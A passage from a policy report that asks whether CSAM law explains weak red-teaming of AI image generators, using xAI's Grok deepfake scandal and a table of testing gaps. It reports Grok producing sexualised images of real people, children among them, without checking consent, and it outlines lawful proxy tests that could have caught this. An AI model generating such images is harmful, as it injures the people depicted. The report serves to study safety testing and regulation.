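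After the episode, Pfefferkorn renewed her call for a safe harbor and wrote that current law makes companies afraid to test, according to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026). If the law were the main reason the fault was missed in this case, lawful tests should not have been able to reveal it.

But simple, lawful tests would very probably have revealed the problem. Staff at xAI, the company that makes Grok, could have uploaded photographs of consenting adult colleagues and asked Grok for pictures of them in swimwear. If Grok produced them, staff would have learned that it altered photographs of real people without checking for consent. To assess the risk to children, they could have disconnected the image generator and checked whether Grok's filters recognized a child in an ordinary family photograph and blocked the request. These tests could not have shown how explicit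 the pictures of children would become, but they would have given the company enough reason to disable the feature.

Common Sense Media, an outside group, found serious problems when it tested Grok's app, website and X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" in January. The testers already knew about the scandal, so this does not prove they would have found the fault beforehand.

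The company also received warnings that did not depend on testing. Security teams at X repeatedly told managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Insiders also said that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while competitors had several dozen. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that months earlier *Business Insider* had interviewed about a dozen xAI workers who had seen many users request AI-generated CSAM.

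According to The Independent, unnamed employees alleged that xAI ignored staff concerns and cut safeguards against sexual material to make Grok more popular. Their allegations fit X's public record. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One of the reports classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok still hosted sexual deepfakes of adult celebrities after the scandal. CSAM law did not prevent xAI from looking for these images on its own service.

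The Grok episode is weak evidence that the law causes the gaps in testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. However, Pfefferkorn described xAI as an outlier among large companies, so its conduct reveals little about a company with a large safety team whose lawyers will not let it run a direct test. The Stanford interviews are better evidence about such companies.

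The law would also have mattered more after the scandal than before it. Once xAI had changed its safeguards, it could check them with lawful proxies but could not lawfully try to generate CSAM to see whether the changes worked. Blocking the obvious requests may not be enough, because an innocent prompt can also produce CSAM.

### How much of the gap the law explains

The table gives estimates of how much of each gap would remain if good-faith testers had a workable exemption from CSAM law and clear guidance on weapons information.

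| Gap | The law's share | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody directly tests an image generator for CSAM | Large | Companies unwilling to pay for the test or expose staff to the images |
| Researchers have not validated a CSAM proxy | Large | The work of comparing proxy and direct tests across many models |
| Weapons tests leave out the most dangerous questions | Small, except for nuclear weapons | Good reasons not to write or circulate the answers |
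| Outsiders cannot check the results | Small for most tests | Fear of bad publicity and of helping attackers |
| Open-weight models, video and small developers get little testing | Moderate | Lack of money and of anyone responsible for modified models |
| Foreign experts cannot join a test | Moderate, mainly for controlled weapons information | Secrecy rules and companies' own restrictions |

**Harm to testers** would become a bigger concern if direct CSAM tests became legal, because more people would see the images. Work that does not involve CSAM can also be distressing. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI asked staff to sign a waiver warning that sexual and violent content might traumatize them. Software can generate prompts and blur images, but Kale and colleagues say human testers are still needed to find out how image generators respond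 to unusual prompts. Pixel Envy complains that companies often outsource red teaming to contractors in developing countries, so those contractors might bear this harm.

The cost of fixing a fault can discourage a company from even looking for it, including when the search is lawful. If a developer discovers CSAM in its training data after releasing a model, the surest remedy is to remove the images and retrain the model from scratch, which may cost far more than the test that found them. Cheaper methods try to remove the material's influence on the model, but they cannot guarantee success.

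Weak incentives to test make this worse. Kale and colleagues note that developers can still release models without safeguards against CSAM, and Pfefferkorn points to strong demand for sexual content. A company that tests carefully may lose customers to one that does not. The EU's new ban on systems without adequate safeguards should help, but Vergnolle argues that Europe could have done more with its existing rules. X wrote its own risk reports and left out Grok, and the European Commission's investigation is still open. A legal exemption would let willing companies run better tests, but unwilling companies would also need a regulator to check whether they test at all.
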